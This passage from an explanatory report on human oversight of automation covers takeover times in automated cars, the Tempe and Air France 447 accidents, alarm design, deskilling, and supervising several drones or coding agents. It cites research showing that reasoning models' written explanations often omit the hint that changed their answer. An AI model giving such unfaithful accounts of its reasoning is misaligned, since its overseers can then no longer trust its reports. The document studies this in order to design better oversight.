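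Confidence figures help only if they are accurate, which is a particular problem with language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that these models guess because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore gains by guessing, however small its chance of being right. They propose tests that deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated confidence threshold. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

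Better tests might improve future models, but the plant has to check the system it has. Its engineers can collect all the doses that the system marked as 90% certain and see whether about nine in ten were right. They should do this separately for wet and dry weather, because a system that is 98% accurate in dry weather and 60% accurate in floods could still be right about 90% of the time overall.

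### Explanations and the system's own account

Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, separates transparency from explanation. Transparency concerns the present and near future and supports situation awareness, while explanation mostly concerns the past and builds the operator's mental model. For example, an explanation of why the system recommended a dose an hour ago does not tell the operator what is happening now. The two can overlap when the operator has time to read an explanation before deciding. In an emergency there usually isn't time, so long explanations belong in training or in a review after the shift.

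Researchers disagree about how much information operators can take in while an AI system is acting. Some argue that live transparency matters more for systems that keep learning, because an operator's mental model soon goes out of date. Others reply that people in demanding military work are too busy to evaluate a system while it acts, so they must learn about it beforehand or afterwards. The National Academies committee left the question open. The answer probably depends on the pace of the work. For example, a water operator with 20 minutes to act can use more live information than a pilot under attack.

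Early medical AI programs such as MYCIN could explain a conclusion by listing the rules they had applied. These explanations were often longer than people wanted, but they described how the program had reached its conclusion. Modern AI systems learn from data and have no list of rules to print. A language model can write a fluent account of its reasoning, but the account may leave out what determined the answer.

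In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The percentages may differ for newer models, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can omit the real cause of an answer.

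The water plant should therefore use ordinary software to track the AI system's data, rather than rely on the system to report which data it used. The software can record each input as it passes it to the system and show the input's time on the screen. If the system's account mentions "current river conditions" but the record shows a reading from noon, the operator can see the conflict. The record cannot show how the system weighed its inputs, so the plant still needs to test how the system's recommendations respond to changed data.

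### One screen, before and after

At 14:00 on the wet afternoon, the operator has about 20 minutes left to raise the dose if the chlorine keeps falling at the same rate as in the past hour. If the rate is between 0.25 and 0.40 milligrams per litre an hour, the chlorine will reach the minimum in 45 to 72 minutes, which leaves 5 to 32 minutes to act. The table compares the plant's existing screen with one that follows the principles above.

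| | Existing screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Separate pages for river, pumps, outlet and tank | One page for safe water, with tank and pumps in a strip at the top |
| Chlorine | Outlet 0.8 | Outlet 0.8, minimum 0.5; water using up 1.2, compared with 0.9 an hour ago |
| Projection | None | At this dose, minimum reached at about 15:00 (14:45 to 15:12); change the dose by 14:05 to be safe |
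| Recommendation | Dose 2.0, confidence 94% | Dose 2.0, based on a river reading from 12:00; predicted outlet 1.1, actual 0.8 |
| Mode and limits | "AI ON" | Dose changes only if you approve; advice unreliable without a current river reading |

The new screen gives the operator grounds to reject the recommendation without reading an explanation. Its projection comes from the outlet trend and does not use the river sensor, so it can expose an error the AI system has missed. But the projection is also automated, and it assumes that the chlorine will keep falling at a rate within the stated range. Heavier rain could make it fall faster. The page should include the graph of past outlet readings so the operator can see when the trend no longer fits them.

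### Finding out that a display has failed

A team that judges a new display only by user ratings and overall performance can miss that operators have become worse at catching the system's errors. Suppose that 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong. With the old screen, operators accept 90% of good recommendations and 60% of bad ones. With the new screen, they accept 97% and 80%. The share of correct decisions rises from 89.5% to 96.2%, but the share of bad recommendations that operators catch falls from 40% to 20%.

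The team should therefore count the two kinds of decision separately in a simulator, with errors planted among many correct recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in accepted errors, it needs about 80 planted errors with each screen. If ten operators use both screens, that is eight errors per operator on each. The number needed is somewhat higher in practice because one person's repeated decisions tend to be alike. Some of the errors should be ones that the new screen does not highlight, such as a faulty outlet sensor, which would also make the screen's projection wrong.

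SAGAT questions can show whether operators understand the chlorine trend better and whether they have lost track of anything else. The nuclear start-up experiment is a reason to also ask about the tank and pumps, and to time how long operators take to notice a problem there. If operators know more about the chlorine but take longer to notice problems with the tank, the new screen has only shifted their attention from the tank to the chlorine.

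Once the screen is in use, the plant can check its records for signs of trouble. Operators who keep opening the old river page before accepting a dose probably need something the new page lacks. If operators still take as long as before to notice a stale reading, the warning is not working. People who have spent months on a design can usually find a reason to keep it, so the team should decide in advance which results would lead it to change or withdraw the screen.

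## Handing control back to a person

Until now, the old dose kept running while the water operator made up her mind. If the manager lets the AI system set the doses itself, she may have to take over a process she has not been controlling, either because the system has stopped or because she has to stop it.

Researchers have studied such takeovers most closely in cars. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road. With conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message. The time budget is the number of seconds between the request and the moment the car reaches a situation the automation cannot handle, such as a broken-down car in the lane. The takeover time is how long the driver takes to resume control.

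### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

A driver who takes over has to notice the request, look at the road, understand the traffic, decide what to do and do it. Measured times show that drivers often act before they understand the traffic.

| Step | What researchers timed | Seconds after the request or first look |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 |
| Get ready to act | Hands reach the wheel | 1.5 |
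| Look | Driver checks the mirrors | About 3 |
| Act | First deliberate steering or braking | 2.7 on average |
| Understand | Driver knows where the other cars are | 7 to 12 |
| Understand | Driver knows which cars are faster or slower | 20 or more |
| Settle | Steering returns to normal | Up to 30 |

The times for eyes, hands and mirrors come from a simulator experiment by Christian Gold and others. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) summarise it in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* and report their own experiment on understanding the surrounding traffic. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road with four or six other cars, seen from the driver's seat. The clips lasted 1 to 20 seconds. After each one, people placed the cars on a map of the road and marked how fast each was going compared with their own car.

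People placed the cars more accurately the longer they watched, but improved little after 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds. Positions belong to level 1 awareness, but a driver also needs the speeds to project whether a gap will still be there in five seconds. The participants were young and only watched, and drivers may not need the whole layout to avoid one obstacle. The figures are therefore a better guide to how long drivers need to form a full picture of the traffic than to how long they need before they can take over safely.

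Other measures of understanding give similar figures. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator study in which drivers resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. They needed at least 8 seconds to detect the hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness.

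In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet while a realistic simulator drove for them. When asked to take control, they did so in 4.1 seconds on average. Many needed more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of looking at the road, and their steering stayed unusually variable for up to 30 seconds. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that for 15 to 25 seconds a driver may hold the wheel without being ready for a new hazard. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 400 to 670 metres in that time. No emergency followed the takeovers, so the experiment did not test this danger directly.

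Researchers have no separate measure of how long the decision takes, but its quality suffers when time is short. In Gold's experiment, drivers avoided the obstacle whether they had 5 or 7 seconds to take over. But those with 5 seconds were more likely to brake than to steer around it, and they checked their mirrors and blind spots less than the others.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They found that drivers take over sooner when the situation is urgent, when they have already taken over once in the experiment, and when the request is a sound or a vibration. Drivers take over later when they are holding a device or doing something that needs their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

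*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that average takeover times across studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Part of this range reflects motivation. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry, so its average is a poor measure of how fast people can respond.

Individual drivers vary too, and a few take far longer than the rest, which matters because collisions happen to these outliers. Claims Journal (2017) reports that in one study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Eriksson and Stanton therefore advise designers to allow for the full range instead of the mean or median. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) makes the same point about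 the 129 studies, which averaged over people.

Suppose half of all drivers take over within 2.5 seconds and the times follow a typical skewed curve with an average of 2.8 seconds. Then about 8 drivers in 100 need more than 5 seconds, 2 in 100 need more than 7, and 3 in 1,000 need more than 10. If 100,000 cars each issue one takeover request a month, and each request gives the driver 7 seconds to respond, about 2,000 drivers a month will not have touched the controls in time.

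Experiments commonly give drivers 7 seconds to take over, and the time budgets that experimenters recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that, instead of using a fixed budget, the car should predict how long the particular driver will need in the current traffic and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budget was 6 seconds longer. The total of about 9 seconds is roughly enough for a driver to learn where the other cars are, but not how fast they are going.

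Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. A driver who gets a takeover request long before any problem is visible may think it is a false alarm and ignore it.

### What drivers do with the attention that automation frees

de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, compared two kinds of automation with manual driving. Adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car in front while the driver steers. Highly automated driving does both. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 by hand, 38.6 with cruise control and 22.7 with high automation. They also completed 12% more tasks on a screen in the car with cruise control, and 161% more with high automation.

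Automation made drivers more aware of the road when they used the freed attention to watch it, and less aware when they used it for something else. Soldiers told to look for objects beside a test route spotted 47% of them in an automated convoy and 39% when driving by hand. But on one test track, 8 of 30 people fell asleep in an automated car, even though the experimenters had warned them that the steering might fail.

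How well drivers coped with an emergency depended largely on how much time and warning they had. When a car in front braked hard and the automation failed without warning, 43% of drivers with high automation would have crashed, compared with 22% with cruise control. In another study, the automation failed two seconds before a bend. A sound played as it failed, but all five drivers went off the road. But inattentive drivers who got 5 or 7 seconds' warning of a stationary object avoided it. Most of these results come from simulator drives of about an hour, too short to show the complacency that may develop over months.

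Most cars that automate both steering and speed are only partially automated, so their drivers are supposed to keep watching. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies of such cars with 1,482 participants and found no overall difference in workload between partial automation and manual driving. Supervising the car was apparently easier than driving it only when the driver also had something else to do. These results conflict only partly with the 2014 figures, because de Winter and colleagues included more capable automation and relied on drivers' own ratings.

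Drivers of partially automated cars looked away from the road more. The difference was about half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium-sized effect, and the analysis found no sign that it was inflated because some results went unpublished. The evidence that drivers also take up more side tasks is weaker. The three simulator samples showed a large increase, but the seven road samples showed no statistically significant increase. An experimenter sat in the car in nearly all the road studies, which may have made drivers more careful.

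Drivers supervising an automated car may fail to step in even when they are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments that Volvo ran on a test track. Seventy-six drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes, after which it approached a stationary car or bag that it would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. The experimenters had told some drivers what the system could not do and that they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor the instructions prevented the crashes.

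Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers expected the car to deal with the object. They perceived the object (level 1 awareness) but made the wrong projection, because half an hour of faultless driving had led them to form a wrong mental model of the car.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving vehicle that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to step in if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

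| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What reached the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman; the software classed her as a vehicle, outside the car's path | No alert; she was looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The laser scanner's label changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | No alert |
| 2.6 | Label changed to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | No alert |
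| 1.5 | Object of unknown type partly in the path; software planned to steer around it | No alert |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the path; software held back hard braking for one second | No alert; she looked up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Car began to slow gently | First alert sounded |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering switched the automation off | |

Every time the software changed the object's label, it discarded the record of the object's earlier movements, so it kept failing to predict that the woman would cross the lane. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator had no way to follow what the software was doing, but she could have seen the woman. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had been looking at her phone instead, and had looked away from the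 road for about a third of the trip.

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, but people need about 0.5 seconds just to look up from another task. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres a second. A driver with an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds would have travelled 54 metres before braking and about 28 more before stopping, so they would have needed the alert a little over four seconds before impact. Four seconds before impact, the software still placed the woman outside the car's path. No alert based on its prediction of a collision could have come in time for a distracted operator to stop, so the design depended on an operator who was already watching.

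The company had made that less likely by moving from two operators per vehicle to one a few months earlier and by seldom checking the cabin video for inattention. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the test system was driving. In Volvo's simulations for the investigators, that braking prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations. The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and the company's weak oversight as a contributing factor. It is a separate question whether her lack of awareness explains the crash or itself needs to be explained.

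### Air France 447, 2009

The crew of Air France flight 447 had more than four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash, according to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. The autopilot disconnected with an audible warning when ice blocked the airspeed tubes. The co-pilot who was flying took the controls about a second later. Within 11 seconds of the disconnection, the other co-pilot correctly said that they had lost the speed readings.

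The procedure for this was to hold a known nose angle and engine setting until the readings came back, but nobody called for it. The flying pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, losing speed. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound, meaning the wings were about to lose lift. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

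The captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. The displays showed the correct altitude, rate of descent and nose angle, and the airspeed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most. But the cockpit had no display of the angle at which air met the wings, which would have shown the stall directly. The three pilots now had most of the level 1 information, but they never combined it to identify the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

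This takeover was excellent by the measure most driving studies use, since a pilot was at the controls within about a second, but the crew never understood what was happening. The BEA found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in handling unreliable airspeed. The autopilot normally flew the plane at that altitude, so they had to learn to do it during the emergency.

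### Alarms that come too late, too often or without meaning

The Tempe alert was late partly because Uber's engineers had built in the one-second delay before hard braking, as the system sometimes detected dangers that were not there. Making any alarm more sensitive helps it sound earlier and miss fewer dangers, but also leads to more false alarms.

Real problems are rare, which makes the trade-off between false alarms and missed problems worse than people expect. Suppose an alarm at the water plant checks the dose 144 times a day, 1 check in 1,000 involves a real problem, and the alarm catches 99% of these. If it also sounds in 2% of normal checks, the operator hears about three false alarms a day and a real one about once a week. Only about 1 alarm in 21 is real, so she can reasonably expect each one to be false. If the engineers make the alarm less sensitive, so that it catches 90% of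 problems and sounds in 0.2% of normal checks, nearly 1 alarm in 3 is real, but it misses 1 problem in 10.

An alarm can also sound too late because of where its threshold is set. Plants often set alarms at the limit itself, which for chlorine at the outlet is 0.5 milligrams per litre. But a new dose takes 40 minutes to show there. If the operator needs another 10 minutes to understand the situation and decide, the alarm has to sound 50 minutes before the reading would reach the limit. If the reading is falling by 0.3 milligrams per litre an hour, the alarm has to sound at 0.75. An alarm based on the projected time to the limit would give the operator those 50 minutes at any rate of fall.

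The stall warning on flight 447 shows how an alarm can give misleading feedback by sounding when the crew does the right thing and stopping when they do the wrong thing. The computers treated any measured airspeed below 60 knots as invalid and silenced the warning. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the stall continued. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed became valid and the warning sounded again.

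An alarm at the plant that reads "AI OFF" would only alert the operator to the handover. A better message would read: "Automatic dosing stopped: no river reading since 12:00. Dose held at 2.0. Outlet 0.8 and falling, minimum at about 15:00. Change the dose by 14:05." It gives the cause, the present state, the projection and the deadline, so the operator needs less time to understand the situation. The message should also include anything the system has been compensating for. If the controller has been turning up a clogged pump for hours, the operator takes over a pump with no spare capacity, and she needs to know that before she relies on it.

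### Staged warnings and automatic fallbacks

A staged warning begins with an early notice and becomes more urgent. In a test-track study for the American road-safety regulator, summarised by Schwarz and colleagues, drivers took over about 2.2 seconds after an urgent alert and 17 seconds after the start of a four-stage one. In Schwarz and colleagues' own simulator experiment, drivers approaching a motorway exit got three alerts, ten seconds apart. Some took over after the first alert, but the largest group took over only after the third, about 22 seconds in, and one driver took more than 31 seconds.

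Staged warnings therefore give drivers more time, but nobody has shown that drivers use it to look at the road. A driver who finishes a trivia question during the first two stages is no better prepared than one who got a short warning. In a planned handover, the system could use the first stage to ask the person to check the situation, for instance by having the water operator confirm the outlet trend, and only then offer the controls.

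Some people will not respond at all, so the automation needs a way to reach a safe state without them. A United Nations regulation for cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop. Nearly everyone can touch the wheel in that time, but by the measurements above, it is barely enough to learn the layout of the traffic.

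### Watching the driver

Driver monitoring systems use a camera, or sensors in the steering wheel, to judge whether the driver is ready to take back control. Since July 2026, European Union rules have required every new car to have a system that warns drivers who look away for too long. Above 50 kilometres per hour, the warning comes after about 3.5 seconds of looking down, for example at a phone. Such a system would have warned the operator in Tempe, but not the Volvo drivers who crashed, because they were looking straight at the object.

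Better measures of readiness are still experimental. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* proposes counting how many times per second the driver's eyes settle on something new. It uses data from people watching animated clips to test its model of how awareness builds up. The count might distinguish active scanning from a blank stare, but it cannot show what the driver expects the car to do.

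In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system. In more than half of the crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for what Autopilot let them do, and that drivers expected more of the system than it could do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks, and NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the stronger checks were adequate.

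In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. The investigation is examining, among other things, whether drivers had any warning or enough time to step in. When a car suddenly makes a mistake without asking the driver to take over, the driver has only until the mistake becomes dangerous to notice and respond.

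### Asking questions during monitoring

Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tried to keep people ready to take over from automation by questioning them while they monitored it. Eight staff members and students at a Dutch university supervised a simulated air traffic system that directed all the aircraft. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen, and they had 30 seconds to answer. Some sessions used easier questions about facts and their meaning ("Is this a heavy aircraft?"). Others used harder questions about meaning and what would happen next, such as whether one aircraft had to overtake another to avoid a conflict. After 7 or 29 minutes the automation failed, an alarm sounded, and the participants had to direct the aircraft by hand.

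Workload rose sharply at the takeover. After 29 minutes of monitoring, it rose less for people who had answered the harder questions than for those who had answered the easier ones. But they did not control the traffic significantly better, as measured by the distances between aircraft, the number of instructions and the time spent in collision alerts.

The experiment had only eight participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit, and none were professional controllers. It also had no condition without questions, so the results only show how the two kinds of question compare. Some participants found the questions annoying or unclear and guessed. Kim and colleagues think the tool may suit training better than live operations, since it distracts people and gives them no practice at the controls. The water plant could engage its operator without quizzing her by having her enter a forecast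 of the outlet reading once an hour, which she could then compare with the actual reading.

### Loss of skill and practice by hand

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) is the best-known recent study of lost skill. It covers four Polish centres that began using AI detection in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the video while the doctor moves the camera through the bowel. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. In the three months before the change, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months after it, when the centres were using AI for some patients and not for others, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 done without AI.

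The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the marks become less attentive when they have to search without them. If so, these experts lost some of their level 1 awareness within months.

The doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so other explanations are possible. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and so may the number of procedures each doctor did in a day. In procedures done with AI after the change, doctors found growths in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than the 28.4% they had found without AI before the change. A loss of skill might have outweighed the help from the AI system, but patients with fewer growths or busier doctors would explain both declines more simply. The study is a good reason to look for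 the same effect elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

The water plant can run a cleaner test by giving its operators the same kinds of simulated fault before automatic dosing begins and every few months afterwards, with the AI system switched off. The difficulty then does not vary with the season. Half the operators could also dose by hand for a short period in every shift, as Bainbridge suggested, while the others practise only in the simulator. If both groups get slower at finding the right dose, the operators need more practice or the plant needs less automation. If only the simulator group gets slower, simulator sessions are not enough.

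Practice has to include taking over in the middle of a failure. An hour of dosing by hand in dry weather keeps an operator familiar with the controls, much as ordinary flying kept the crew of flight 447 familiar with theirs, but it doesn't prepare the operator for that situation. The simulator can add a failed river sensor, a clogged pump and an alarm that doesn't sound, and start the operator in the middle of the problem with no time to get a feel for the process first.

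## Supervising many systems or AI agents at once

If automatic dosing leaves the water operator with little to do, her company may give her a second plant to supervise, and then a third. She can manage this easily while they all run normally, but supervising them becomes harder when two plants need her attention at the same moment, or when one develops a fault while she is looking at another.

### Estimating how many systems one person can handle

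Suppose the company also inspects its pipelines with drones. A drone flies to the next valve by itself in 6 minutes, then hovers until the operator has looked at its pictures and set the next leg, which takes her 2 minutes. Each drone takes 2 minutes of her time in every 8-minute cycle, so she can keep four drones busy.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, turned this reasoning into an estimate called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it working acceptably again. One robot takes up IT ÷ (NT + IT) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

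fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

For the drones, this gives 6 ÷ 2 + 1 = 4. The "+ 1" is the drone the operator is handling while the others fly.

A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down. At half speed, a drone needs 12 minutes per leg, and fan-out rises to 7. But the operator still handles one leg every 2 minutes, so seven slow drones inspect the pipeline no faster than four fast ones.

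Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking, which logs don't record. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure how many robots people keep active and use the equation to compute the interaction effort. If operators can keep only three drones flying, interaction time must be 6 ÷ (3 − 1), or 3 minutes, even if the log shows 2 minutes of clicking.

Fan-out is the upper limit on how many systems one operator can supervise. An operator with a fan-out of four drones would be busy for her whole shift if she supervised all four. Earlier studies found that performance suffers significantly when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep her busy 75% of the time, so by that rule she should have two.

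### Time lost before the operator notices

The estimate also assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because she has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs her. With both kinds of waiting time (WT) included, the formula becomes:

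fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone hovers for an extra minute before the operator notices it, she can handle 6 ÷ (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 drones instead of 4. She can also handle only 3 if she notices each drone at once but needs an extra minute to work out again where it was and what it was looking for. Cummings and Mitchell count that minute as interaction time, so it adds to the same denominator.

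They tested the idea with 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated military drones on a planned mission and had to change the plan when targets or threats changed. Each participant used one of four displays. The first listed the schedule as a table, and the second drew it as a timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and suggested changes. The fourth used the timeline and let the drones arm and fire automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

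Waiting caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for waiting caused by interactions and 35 for queues. It made up 63% of all waiting when the plan rarely changed and 72% when it changed often. Including waiting time cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The cut was 36% even with automatic firing, which left operators the least to do.

The display with suggestions worked badly. People who used it kept trying to perfect the schedule and overlooked drones that needed their attention. With only three people per display, this could partly reflect chance differences between the people assigned to each one. But the new displays in the nuclear start-up experiment may have distracted operators in the same way.

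The extended formula is easy to misuse. Queues grow as vehicles are added, so a waiting time measured with four drones does not hold for eight. The formula also treats the time an operator takes to notice that a vehicle needs attention as work time, although the operator is idle. Cummings and Mitchell present it as a more realistic upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not as a prediction.

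Neglect time combines how long the robot can really work alone with how long the person thinks it can, according to Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) in *Fan-Out Revisited*. They found that the two most common earlier models overestimate fan-out. If the water operator distrusts the drones and checks each one after 2 minutes of flight, her fan-out is only 2. If she expects a drone to manage alone for 10 minutes, it hovers uselessly for the last 4 minutes.

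Awareness can be lost, inaccurate, incomplete or excessive as well as late, according to CSIRO's *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), which summarises interviews with people who work alongside robots in settings such as mines and operating theatres. Excess awareness adds to workload and fatigue. For example, an operator with four drones does not need live video from the three that are still flying to their valves.

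### Monitoring different kinds of vehicle

The formulas assume that all the vehicles are alike. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the kind of vehicle a person supervises matters. Eighteen people at Cranfield University each monitored a simulated self-driving car in some trials and a drone in others. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in on it, and the participant reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

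Participants had camera views on screens, a vest that vibrated at a spot matching the direction of each hazard, or both. The screens were off in the vest-only trials. After each trial, participants rated their situation awareness with SART and their workload on a standard scale.

| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
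| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

People rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, which other drones could approach from above and below as well as from the sides. The vest raised awareness ratings without significantly changing workload. These are self-ratings, though, and people who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than people who could see the scene. Their confidence may have been justified for this task, because the vest supplied exactly the facts the experimenters asked for, but a vibration can't show whether an approaching vehicle is about to turn away.

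Participants supervised only one vehicle at a time, in short trials, so the study does not show how many vehicles a person could handle. It does suggest that a company with a mixed fleet should measure interaction time and waiting time separately for each type of vehicle, since an operator who can handle four cars may not be able to handle two cars and two drones.

### A digital air traffic controller

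An air traffic controller already directs many aircraft at once, and staff shortages are a strong reason to automate the work. *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* estimates that delays in Europe caused by limited air traffic control capacity, particularly too few staff, cost airlines about €1.9 billion a year. Today two controllers manage a sector of airspace together.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed an AI system called DIRC, which can take over some of an air traffic controller's tasks and work alongside one person. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations, human and digital controllers together handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector.

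This result is for routine performance, and "up to" indicates the best case. DLR gives no awareness scores and does not describe what happened when DIRC failed. Suppose a sector's limit is 12 aircraft. A 25% increase makes 15, of which the person might direct eight and DIRC seven. If DIRC stops, the person has all 15, three over the limit, including seven they have not been directing. A human colleague who knew the sector could have taken some of them. Before raising the limit, an air traffic service would need to simulate such a failure at full traffic and freeze the simulation to ask controllers about the aircraft DIRC had been directing.

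DLR also concludes that trust depends on clear information about an AI system's abilities and limits, suitable training, and the gradual introduction of new functions. Gradual introduction would also help with the traffic limit, because the service could raise the limit one aircraft at a time and test a failure at each step.

### Why AI agents do not fit the formula

An operator can see that a drone has stopped at its valve, and has only a few things to do for it. An AI agent that writes code or does office work may follow a bad approach for an hour and look as busy as one that is doing well. It has too many possible actions to list in advance, and its tasks may depend on those of other agents.

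Agents also produce work faster than people can read it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. If an agent writes 170 lines a minute and the programmer reads 30, every minute of the agent's work takes 5.7 minutes to read. Fan-out is then 1 ÷ 5.7 + 1, or about 1.2, however long the agent works. The programmer could supervise three agents and read everything only if each averaged no more than 15 lines a minute, for instance because it spent most of its time waiting for tests.

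Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at their own organisation who regularly run several coding agents. The most common number was three at once. Some interviewees had missed requests for input or lost track of which agent was doing what. They usually started extra agents to fill the time they spent waiting for the first one.

### A dashboard for several agents

Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a tool called ParallelPilot to reduce this burden. It helps the programmer divide a project into tasks and shows which tasks depend on others. It also logs what each agent does and has a dashboard that shows which agents are working, finished, stuck or waiting for an answer.

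Sixteen developers each did two small projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with an ordinary coding assistant, and rated themselves from 1 to 7 on several statements. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit. With ParallelPilot, the developers completed an average of 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2 and finished 63% more tasks per minute. At their busiest moment, they ran an average of 3.25 agents instead of 2.31.

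| What developers rated | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Successfully redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest improvement, but the contrast with the first two rows is clear. The dashboard showed developers that an agent had stopped, which is mostly level 1 awareness. To redirect an agent, they also had to understand its code and foresee where its approach would lead. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the results easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary setup.

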